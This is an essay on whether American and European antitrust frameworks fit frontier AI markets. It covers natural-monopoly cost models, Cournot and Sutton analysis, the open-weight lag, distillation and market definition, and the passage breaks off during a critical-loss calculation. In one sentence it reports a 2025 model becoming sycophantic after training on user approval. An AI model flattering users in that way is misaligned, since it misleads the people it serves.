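# Do traditional antitrust frameworks suit frontier AI markets?

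## What is antitrust law for, and which schools disagree about it?

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, limits the ways private firms can escape competition. It bars rivals from agreeing on prices, blocks some mergers, and prohibits dominant firms from using certain methods to keep challengers out. The oldest federal antitrust statute in the United States, the Sherman Act, dates from 1890. *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* (Marar, 2024) traces it to fears that trusts such as Standard Oil would threaten American democracy as well as harm ordinary citizens. More than 130 countries now have antitrust laws, up from fewer than 30 in the 1980s, according to *Antitrust Undone* (Barnett, 2026).

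Antitrust rules are unusually hard to apply to frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at the time. These models are very expensive to build, and a better one usually arrives within months. Whether antitrust law can cope with such a market depends partly on what the law is for, and American lawyers and economists disagree about that, sometimes bitterly.

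### The rules in the United States and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans any agreement "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would outlaw ordinary partnerships, so the Supreme Court has confined them to unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing among competitors and bid rigging, are illegal regardless of their effects. Judges assess nearly all others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits case by case. The plaintiff must first show harm. If the plaintiff does, the defendant must offer a justification, which the plaintiff may try to rebut. Marar notes that courts have moved many practices out of the per se category in recent decades, so plaintiffs have had more to prove.

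Section 2 forbids monopolization and attempts at it, but not being a monopolist. In *Grinnell* (1966) the Supreme Court held that monopolization requires monopoly power in a relevant market, meaning the set of products and places whose suppliers constrain one another. The firm must also have gained or kept this power wilfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. In *Trinko* (2004) the Court went further, calling the charging of monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system" because the prospect of charging them, at least for a short period, draws firms into taking risks. *Big Isn't Necessarily Bad* (2025) quotes this passage with approval.

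In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Microsoft had broken antitrust law through practices that stopped rivals from challenging its monopoly in PC operating systems. The monopoly itself was legal. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not break the law by winning 90% of its market with the best model, but it might if it then paid cloud companies to turn its rivals away.

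Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914 and strengthened in 1950, covers mergers and acquisitions, including the purchase of part of a company. It forbids those whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" lets an enforcer challenge a deal before it causes harm, but the enforcer has to persuade a judge about the deal's future effects. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue as well.

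Article 101 of the European Union's treaty prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, unless the agreements bring benefits that consumers share. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and a separate regulation governs mergers. Article 102 resembles Section 2 but reaches further, because it lists unfair prices among the abuses, so a dominant firm can, at least in principle, break the law just by overcharging. Barnett says a European case is also typically easier to prove than an American monopolization case, and regards this as a defect. European courts more often use tests that condemn conduct for its form, while American courts usually require evidence of its effects. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 added flat prohibitions for the largest platforms, which cannot defend their conduct by claiming offsetting efficiencies.

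The European rules draw on the ordoliberal tradition, which values decentralized markets for their own sake. In an interview with Competition Policy International (2018), an official of Germany's competition authority said one benefit of competition is that it keeps too much power out of a few hands. But the official declined to take on inequality or environmental protection, which other laws can address.

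### The AI stack

These rules would apply to a chain of suppliers called the AI stack. The bottom layer is the chips that do the calculations. Stucke and Ezrachi report in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that Nvidia supplied most of this processing power as of 2024. The next layer is cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out data centres full of these chips. Chips and cloud together provide compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most developers rent compute because they cannot afford to own enough of it.

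Models come next, and firms such as Anthropic train them and sell access to them. Applications turn a model into something people can use at work or at home. Microsoft, for example, has built OpenAI's models into its own software. Distribution, the route to the user, comes last. Many people, for instance, reach AI products through Apple's phones and app store.

Some firms work at several layers of the supply chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models, builds applications and owns a phone operating system. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a competitive supply chain as one in which every layer has several rivals and no firm works at more than one layer. Many economists would reject this demanding benchmark, because a firm may cover two stages of production simply because it is cheaper.

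### Consumer welfare

Until the 1970s, American enforcers mostly judged a market by its structure. Because studies had linked concentration to high profits, enforcers took a small number of sellers as a sign of weak competition. The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers around the University of Chicago, disputed both the studies and this inference. They argued that a market may be concentrated because its largest firms are the most efficient. They also expected new entrants to erode any monopoly that a court left alone. They therefore worried more about false positives (condemning harmless conduct) than false negatives (letting harmful conduct pass). Khan (2020), an opponent of the school, recounts this history in *The End of Antitrust History Revisited* and singles out the assumption of easy entry as a weak point.

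Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, supplied the legal theory. In 1966 he argued that consumer welfare was Congress's only goal in passing the Sherman Act in 1890, and that courts should be "guided exclusively" by it. The Supreme Court took up the idea in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), borrowing Bork's description of the act as a "consumer welfare prescription".

Bork's account of what Congress intended has held up poorly as history. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and critic of the standard, collects judgments of it in *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?*, an essay in the same issue of Competition Policy International. One is from the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who wrote in 1989 that not one statement in the legislative record comes close to Bork's conclusions. Hovenkamp nonetheless defends a consumer-welfare standard, and so does the appeals judge Douglas Ginsburg, who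 is willing to doubt Bork's reading of Congress. Ginsburg objects that earlier courts chose freely among conflicting values that have no common measure. The argument for the standard today is that judges can apply it.

Scholars define the consumer-welfare standard differently, so two sides can argue about it at length before noticing that they mean different things. Ginsburg (2023) defines consumer welfare as efficient markets that deliver lower prices and better products. Hovenkamp (2021) wants output, in quantity, quality or innovation, to be as large as sustainable competition allows. Hovenkamp also points out that Bork's version was a general-welfare test, which would let a firm defend a practice as efficient even if the efficiencies could not be proven and consumers paid more.

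Under the version of the standard that courts now use, conduct is unlawful only if it harms buyers through price, output, quality or innovation. Plaintiffs prove harm with economic evidence and business records. When the Department of Justice stopped JetBlue from buying Spirit, a lower-fare rival airline, it confronted executives with documents showing that both companies expected fares to rise on more than a hundred routes. Witnesses added that other airlines cut their fares where Spirit flies. The plaintiff has to prove harm unless the case involves price fixing or closely related conduct. Merger law partly shifts that burden. Under their guidelines, the agencies presume harm above certain thresholds of concentration, and the merging firms must rebut that presumption. The standard is neutral on size, and Barnett lists agnosticism about the best market structure among its core features.

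The "consumer welfare" standard covers more than low prices, though people often assume otherwise. In the AT&T–Time Warner case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that harm to competition includes "decreased product quality and reduced innovation" (quoted in American Affairs' *Antitrust in the Digital Age*), so the standard can apply to a chatbot even if it is free. *Antitrust in the Digital Age* prefers this standard to its rival but concedes that courts too often treat price differences as the main sign of harm, because other kinds are difficult to quantify. Wu calls this habit "price fixation" and argues that it lets through conduct that blocks entrants or slows innovation. The definition is therefore broad enough, but plaintiffs have trouble proving harms other than higher prices in court.

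### The neo-Brandeisian view

Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, wanted power and opportunity spread widely through the economy. *The New Brandeis Movement* describes a group of present-day scholars, lawyers and journalists as heirs to that view. The best known of them is Lina Khan, a legal scholar who wrote the paper and chaired the FTC under President Biden.

According to Khan, the Chicago School changed both beliefs about how firms behave and the purpose of antitrust law. Better economics can correct the beliefs, and a later generation of economists spent years doing so, but it cannot settle what the law is for. On that question, neo-Brandeisians return to older authorities. Wu favours Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *Alcoa* (1945), a case about the aluminium monopoly. Hand read the Sherman Act as reflecting a belief that great consolidations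 are "inherently undesirable, regardless of their economic results".

On this view, harm is damage to the competitive process and to open market structure, even if no buyer has yet paid more. Khan wrote in 2017, as quoted in American Affairs, that the law should promote "not welfare but competitive markets". Steinbaum and Stucke propose a standard that aims primarily to disperse significant private power, including along supply chains and in the labour market.

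Wu has done the most to turn the view into a test a judge could apply. The central question comes from a Brandeis opinion of 1918: is the conduct part of the competitive process, or is it meant to "suppress or even destroy competition"? An enforcer would work through five matters:

- whether the complainant is a challenger or an incumbent in decline;
- whether the accused firm has enough market power (the ability to hold price above, or quality below, the competitive level for a sustained period) to affect competition at all;
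- whether its method was a better or cheaper product, or something like sabotage, an exclusionary contract or predatory pricing;
- whether there is evidence of excluded rivals or raised costs;
- whether political values are at stake, as when a merger would preserve an oligopoly with influence over government.

Wu compares the judge to a football referee, who can call fouls but could hardly officiate to maximize the fans' welfare.

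Khan relies more on evidence about structure: barriers to entry, conflicts of interest, gatekeepers, control of data and bargaining power. Under Wu's test, the plaintiff still has to make its case first but has less to prove, because the case does not ultimately depend on showing that consumers were harmed. Khan would also shift much of antitrust from case-by-case judging to rulemaking by administrative agencies. That could further reduce the plaintiff's burden, since a general rule settles in advance what the plaintiff would otherwise have to prove in each case.

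Wu's test is looser than it looks. Every firm that cuts its price means to take business from somebody, so the test depends on telling foul methods from fair ones, and Wu gives examples of foul methods but no definition. Elsewhere in Competition Policy International, Dorsey, Rybnicek and Wright argue that a vague standard rewards firms for lobbying the agencies against their rivals. They also cite *Brown Shoe* (1962), in which the Supreme Court said that Congress had accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" for the sake of small local businesses. Melamed and Petit (2018), in *Before "After Consumer Welfare"*, reply that Wu misunderstands how the law already works under the consumer-welfare standard. Wu's defence is that the existing standard is no firmer, since economics "does not yield answers, but arguments". This is a fair criticism of the claim to scientific certainty, but it does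 not show that judges would be more predictable as referees.

Size alone is not unlawful in the United States today, and neo-Brandeisians do not hold that it is, though critics often reduce their school to "big is bad". In American Affairs' version of that summary, a large company is always a threat to competition and the only remedy is more competitors. Wu's test, however, applies only when there is suspect conduct or a merger. Khan wrote in 2018 that antimonopoly does not mean "big is bad", referring to natural monopolies, which are markets that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. For these, Khan recommends utility regulation, which can keep the economies of scale and prevent the abuses.

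*Big Isn't Necessarily Bad* objects that Khan takes back her concession that size alone is not bad when she says policy must look at the structure and process of competition, not outcomes. The objection has some merit, because Khan's school does treat size as a warning sign. Wu wants enforcers to stop mergers while concentration is still building and to make break-ups an ordinary remedy again. A very large firm would have more to fear under such a regime than it does now, although the law still could not act against it until it did something or bought something.

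### Dynamic competition

The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that the competition that counts comes from new products, new technologies and new kinds of organization. Such competition threatens existing firms in "their foundations and their very lives", while ordinary rivalry only reduces their profits. Teece (2020), in *Big Tech, Big Data, and Competition Policy*, builds on that passage and calls static competition, which is competition over the price of existing products, "weak tea" by comparison. Teece later restated the position as putting innovation ahead of efficiency and the future ahead of the present.

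The school criticizes the textbook picture of monopoly. Petit and Teece (2021), in *Innovating Big Tech firms and competition policy*, argue that static models of monopoly misdescribe the size and scope of the largest technology companies. In an earlier draft, *Big Tech, Big Data, and Competition Policy*, they suggest that some leading digital firms are not durable monopolists, since a few strategic errors by management would leave them deeply impaired. *Static and Dynamic Competition*, on David J. Teece's website, summarizes the argument that policy should instead aim at long-term consumer welfare and at what Teece calls dynamic capabilities, roughly a firm's ability to spot new opportunities and reorganize itself to take them.

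On this view, harm is whatever slows the arrival of better products. Evidence of harm would have to come mainly from research pipelines, the rate of entry and how often leading firms have lost their position, and much less from current prices and market shares. If a high market share may be gone in two years, a plaintiff cannot rely on it alone and must show that the firm's power would have lasted. This is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the product that a challenger would have built. The same uncertainty also weakens the defence, because a dominant firm that promises future innovation in return for leniency now is guessing too.

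Teece shares the consumer-welfare school's goal but agrees with Wu that courts give too little weight to slowed innovation and blocked entrants. Teece and Wu disagree about incumbents. Wu suspects that a long-standing monopolist with outdated technology will try to shut out an innovative challenger. Petit and Teece are more confident that the challenger will succeed or that the monopolist will blunder. Much of this disagreement is about how often leading firms lose their position and what they do to keep it, which are factual questions whose answers could differ by industry.

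### Where frontier AI strains the rules

Much of a developer's spending comes before the first sale. Marar compares BERT, an early model from 2018 with 354 million trainable parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), with successors that had hundreds of billions, and notes that larger models cost more to create and run. To recover such large fixed costs, a seller has to charge more than it costs to serve one more user, so a wide margin is poor evidence of market power. But these costs also keep most would-be rivals away from the frontier, which is a reason to suspect market power.

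Products also go out of date faster than cases end. By February 2024 Google's chatbot was on its third model, Gemini Pro, after LaMDA and PaLM 2. A court that measures market share when the complaint is filed may be ruling on a market that no longer exists. Delay can also favour the defendant. The German official in Competition Policy International warned that a dominant company might drive out its competitors before a slow authority reached its decision.

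Many AI products are cheap or free to the user. Germany amended its competition act in 2017 to make clear that a market can exist where no money changes hands. American law reaches a similar result by considering quality and innovation, though American Affairs acknowledges that harm to these is difficult to prove. A low price may also be predatory, meaning that the seller accepts losses to drive out rivals. But an American plaintiff has to show that the seller could later recoup those losses through higher prices, which is hard to forecast when the product may not last a year.

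Firms that operate at several layers of the AI stack often supply companies they also compete with. As of 2024, Google sold cloud computing to Anthropic while training competing models. Such a firm could engage in foreclosure, which means denying or degrading rivals' access to an input or to customers. Bork thought this danger was slight because he believed a firm would favour its own subsidiary only when that was cheaper, while neo-Brandeisians consider it a central concern.

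Finally, a model can hurt people who never bought it. Stucke and Ezrachi give the examples of models helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and with powerful cyberattacks, and say that such risks extend far beyond antitrust. The consumer-welfare standard leaves out social harms that involve no injury to competition, and Marar would deal with many safety and national-security concerns through separate statutes. The dynamic-competition school also focuses first on buyers, because its goal is long-term consumer welfare. Neo-Brandeisians can take somewhat more of these harms into account, because they consider people as workers and citizens as well as customers. But they target concentrated power, and a small firm can also release a dangerous model.

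## Do the costs of frontier AI lead to a single winner?

Antitrust law mostly assumes that a market can support several competitors if none of them competes unfairly. Some markets cannot, and even Khan recommends regulating those as utilities. Whether frontier AI is one of them depends partly on a definition and partly on how easily a developer with less money can keep up with the leaders.

### Natural monopoly

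Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs, which are subadditive. However one splits total output into q1 and q2, one firm can produce the whole more cheaply than two firms can produce the parts:

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2).

Suppose a developer spends a fixed sum F to train a model and c for each unit of use. One firm supplying q1 + q2 units spends F + c(q1 + q2). Two firms that each train a model and split that output spend 2F + c(q1 + q2). One firm is therefore cheaper by F at every level of output, whether F is a million dollars or ten billion.

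How much a second firm wastes depends on the cost of training a model. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a training cost of about $1 billion for a recent frontier model and perhaps $5 billion for running it for all its users. On those numbers, one firm would spend $6 billion, and two firms sharing the same users would spend $7 billion in total, a sixth more. If training cost $100 million, a second firm would raise total spending by only 2 percent. Buyers might gladly accept either extra cost in return for lower prices and a second team of researchers.

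Goldstein and Salib reject the label "natural monopoly" for AI, arguing that high fixed costs and low running costs are not enough to create one. Their example is a ping-pong ball factory. Once it reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. The example fits AI badly because a trained model is a file, and a developer that runs out of capacity can rent more chips and copy the file onto them without training the model again. AI developers could face the factory's problem only if a shortage of chips made the running cost per unit rise with output.

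Their point about variety is more convincing. Some users prefer Claude's manner, others find ChatGPT stronger at mathematics, and many will pay for both. If buyers want different things, no single model can serve the whole market, however cheap it is to run.

### How many firms a market can hold

Subadditivity describes costs. It does not predict how many firms will survive, and for that economists often start from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each of n firms decides how much to sell, and the price adjusts to the total. Let demand be Q = S(a − p), where S is the size of the market, p the price, and a the price at which nobody buys. In equilibrium each firm earns a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) on each of S(a − c)/(n + 1) units. Its profit before the training bill is therefore S(a − c)²/(n + 1)². If entry is free, firms keep arriving until that profit only just covers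 F, which gives

n + 1 = (a − c)√(S/F).

Suppose a − c is $10, S is 250 million and F is $1 billion. The right-hand side is then 5, so the market has room for four firms. If only F quadruples, the right-hand side falls to 2.5 and only one firm can cover its costs. If only S quadruples, there is room for nine. If both quadruple, S/F stays the same and there is still room for four. A steep rise in training costs alone is therefore not evidence of a coming monopoly, because the number of firms also depends on how fast the market is growing.

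The formula treats F as given, but an AI developer chooses it, because spending more on training buys a better model. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, analyzed this kind of market in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). When firms buy quality with fixed spending, a larger market raises the reward for having the best product, so they spend more. F therefore grows along with S, and the larger market doesn't make room for more firms. Sutton compared about twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries selling plain goods such as salt and sugar, but not in those that advertised heavily, because advertising, like training, is a fixed cost that makes buyers willing to pay more.

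Sutton's result implies a minimum level of concentration, but it does not predict a single winner. In later work on research spending, he added that spending escalates most where one line of research improves products that most buyers regard as substitutes. General-purpose models seem to fit that description well.

### The case for concentration

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) divides a developer's costs into a large fixed cost, an extra cost for each version it adapts to a customer, and a low cost of running the model, so average cost falls as use grows. There are also some economies of scope, since one company can produce models for several uses more cheaply than several companies could produce one each. The first company to enter the market also gains an advantage, although it has to keep spending on marketing and distribution to hold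 it. Newcomers must compete for scarce data, compute and talent.

They conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly and that the market may settle at one producer or a few. They limit this conclusion to the frontier and expect intense competition behind it, with many free models. Their position is therefore closer to their critics' than the two titles suggest.

Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, made a similar argument before ChatGPT existed, in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania expects the average computing cost of each query to "decrease continually" as use grows. The article also describes a loop in which the first application in a market collects data from real customers before any competitor can, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more customers. This loop would favour the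 leader even if training were cheap. Narechania conceded that the fixed costs of software were small beside those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them would waste less. That concession is now dated, because the leading labs will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

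A newer argument concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A lab with the best model can use it to build the next one, and a lab with the most compute can run the most copies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering as making this loop the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. OpenAI researchers have recently been doubling their use of AI coding agents about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But usage could grow much faster than the research it supports. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains to research to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

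### Fast followers and built environments

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, respond to the cost argument by pointing to fast followers, developers that match the frontier some months later at much lower cost. Their examples include Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which have released open-weight models that would have led the field six months earlier. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it.

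Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why following the leading developer should stay cheap. First, training methods improve so fast that, by an Epoch AI estimate they cite, the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. They draw an analogy to nineteenth-century railways. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a second line built a few years after the first would have cost little and could have competed on price. Second, capability follows a power law in compute, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute used. If, for illustration, a model's error fell with the twentieth root of its training compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 12 percent higher.

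The power law describes average error, but a small difference in average error may determine whether a model finishes a long job or gets stuck halfway, and customers pay for finished jobs. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes closed models as repeatedly becoming capable of more valuable tasks, which leaves open models perpetually catching up.

Goldstein and Salib argue against the data loop on the grounds that the main source of progress has changed. Until late 2024, developers improved models mostly by training them to predict ever more human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This requires a large supply of good problems and virtual environments to practise in, which a lab's engineers build. User data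 matter little, and too much training on users' approval can do damage, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became sycophantic.

This weakens the loop from users to better models, but it does not make entry cheaper, because building and using environments takes engineers and compute, which adds to F. User data may also become important again. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by directing a person on site. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert identifies online reinforcement learning, perhaps on live feedback from users, as the first clear technical area that closed labs could dominate. If his forecast is right, a large customer base would again help a lab train better models.

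Goldstein and Salib's best evidence against an early lock-in is that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and computing equipment than any start-up.

### What the frontier costs in 2026, and how many firms can pay

Most cost figures for single training runs are old. OpenAI has said that GPT-4, its 2023 model, cost more than $100 million to train. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, collects estimates of computing costs alone: $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For GPT-5, Goldstein and Salib give only a speculative figure of around $1 billion.

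Company-wide spending is a better guide to late 2026. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so not all of the spending is F. But Epoch AI finds that experiments account for most of AI labs' compute spending, so the cost of the final training run greatly understates the cost of competing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also committing Anthropic to roughly $800 billion of future compute.

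The number of firms at the frontier has hardly changed during this escalation. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI as the clear leader, followed by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2026 Goldstein and Salib counted the same three, and perhaps xAI. Meta is a fifth candidate. Its closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index when it came out in April 2026, compared with 155.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

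Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending rose about ninetyfold over those three years, while the number of frontier firms rose from three to four or five. Sutton's argument would predict roughly this pattern, in which spending grew with the market and there was little room for new firms. At Anthropic, at least, sales seem to have kept up with costs. Mowshowitz reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A slump in demand would strain the less well-funded firms first, because F would stay high while S shrank.

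### Does the lag persist?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models launched with similar lags. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

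Other measures give longer lags, which vary by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for general capability and narrower skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a statistical study posted on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and so cannot train for.

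| Measure | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
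| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months is a fair average of these estimates. The gap between public and private test results suggests that some followers do better on familiar questions than they would in customers' actual work. It is less clear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a lead that comes and goes. Meta's Llama 2 scored barely half as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

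All these measures show how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is different from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If progress at the frontier speeds up, that catch-up time can grow even while the measured lag stays at three months.

### What does following really cost?

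The standard example of a low-cost follower is DeepSeek V3, which cost about $5.6 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. If costs halve every eight months, GPT-4's $100 million would have fallen to about $16 million over that period anyway. The same rate saves a follower only about 40 percent over six months, so a developer that arrives six months late on a tenth of the budget must have other sources of savings.

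Some followers do seem to nearly match a leading model with far less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, with about an eleventh of the compute by these estimates. Other followers have paid nearly the full price. Llama 3.1 405B had one of the shortest lags at launch that Raschka lists, but its computing cost $170 million, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4.

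The $5.6 million figure also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure omits such costs too, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. Both points are true, but the second does little to help an entrant, because V3 is two years old. An entrant would need its own research programme to sell a model near the current frontier. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies behind the frontier, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

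The remaining savings come largely from the leaders' work. A follower can copy their methods. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, several labs had built their own, some with several times less compute. A follower can also train on the leaders' outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting about 16 million exchanges from Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Taboga notes that the claims are contested and that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3.

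Epoch AI's essay examines whether these methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-model labs face. Copying does little to narrow the gap because the leaders also read the followers' papers and hire their researchers. Distillation helps more. It cuts the compute needed several times over, though probably not tenfold, according to an estimate the essay's author calls weak.

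Distillation also works worst on the long tasks that now make frontier models valuable. Taboga explains why with a simple probability calculation. If an imitator has a chance ε of straying from its teacher's path at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 10 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. The leader's model has learned by trial and error how to recover from its own mistakes. The imitator was trained mostly on examples of the teacher doing well, so it has learned little about how to recover. To gain that skill, a follower needs its own reinforcement learning, with the environments and compute that requires.

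### Who pays for the followers?

In the Cournot model, a firm covers its fixed cost F out of its margin. A developer that releases its model's weights for free has little margin, because any cloud company can host the same model and undercut its price. Taboga warns against thinking of open weights as a commons maintained by volunteers. Companies pay for them for strategic reasons. Amazon and Alibaba, which run clouds, and Nvidia, which sells chips, all gain when models are plentiful and cheap.

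Companies' strategies on open models change, however. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Meta's next generation would be closed at first, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba was also shifting toward closed models, while Baidu had moved toward open ones after DeepSeek's success.

Labs without another business to support them are more exposed. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, roughly what Anthropic was spending on compute every three days. It did not price its Kimi K3 model as a bargain. Running a standard set of tests on K3 cost only 29 percent less than on OpenAI's closest model. In the days around K3's release, Zhipu's shares fell 35 percent and MiniMax's 17 percent, far more than those of any large American technology company. Taboga cautions that other news moved prices in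 the same days, but the pattern suggests that investors saw K3 as a threat mainly to other followers. If followers compete away one another's profits, fewer may be able to afford the next round. American export controls on chips, a matter of national security, could reduce the number further.

### If the leaders keep their best models to themselves

The measured lag covers only models the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag between leaders and followers could be longer than three months.

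If the leading lab withholds its best model, followers cannot train on its outputs or see proof that a new method works. The leader can meanwhile use the model for its own research. If progress then depends on how many AI systems a lab can run as researchers, a steady tenfold gap in compute would produce a growing gap in capability, and Goldstein and Salib's argument would fail. This is the most plausible route to tipping, a shift to one dominant firm that later rivals cannot easily reverse.

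Withholding a model is expensive, though. It brings in no sales while the firm still has to pay F, and any rival with a comparable model can release it and take the customers. If four or five firms are close together, none can withhold for long without losing business, unless they all do. A firm with a long lead could withhold its newest model without losing customers, since the older models it sells would still be the best on the market. Followers would keep catching up with those older models, so a competition authority that tracked public scores would see the usual lag of a few months until the leader released its newest model.

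## How is a market drawn around an AI product, and how is power in it measured?

Counting four or five frontier developers assumes that they compete mainly with one another, which a court cannot take for granted. Before it finds monopoly power, a court normally has to define the relevant market, and the definition often decides the case. In *Alcoa*, the aluminium case that Wu admires, the company's share was 90 percent if Judge Hand excluded recycled metal, 64 percent if he included it, and 33 percent if he included it but excluded the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories. Hand chose 90 percent, which he considered enough for a monopoly. He thought 64 percent doubtful and 33 percent plainly too little.

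Both choices arise in AI too. Market shares depend on whether they include the many AI chips Google uses itself, and whether they include open-weight models, which are cheap substitutes for closed ones, much as scrap was for new aluminium.

American plaintiffs can sometimes prove market power directly, by showing that a firm raised prices above the competitive level or cut output. This is harder for vertical agreements, which link firms at different layers of a supply chain, because the Supreme Court held in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) that plaintiffs challenging such agreements must first define a market. Many disputed AI deals are vertical. European enforcers also define markets, but they can establish dominance with a smaller market share than is needed in the US. Since *AKZO* (1991), EU courts have generally presumed that a firm with a lasting share of half the market is dominant.

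### The test on a model API

Economists usually draw a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They start with a narrow group of products and imagine that one firm sells all of them. If that firm could profitably keep the price about 5 percent higher, typically for a year, the group is a market. If too many buyers would leave, the economists add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

Companies can buy access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it text. They pay by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. Suppose the candidate market is all frontier-model APIs, the price is $10 per million tokens, and serving them costs $4. The margin, m, is then 60 percent of the price. A 5 percent price rise lifts the profit on each million tokens from $6 to $6.50. A firm that sold 1,000 units of a million tokens earned $6,000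 before the rise. It now needs to sell only about 923 units to earn the same, so it can lose about 77 units of sales before the rise reduces its profit.

In general, the rise breaks even when (m + Δp)(1 − L) = m, where Δp is the proportional price rise and L the share of sales lost. Solving for L gives the critical loss:

L = Δp/(Δp + m) = 0.05/0.65 = 7.7 percent.

If a price rise would send more than 7.7 percent of sales outside the candidate market, such as to older models, open-weight models or no AI at all, the rise would be unprofitable and the market is too narrow.

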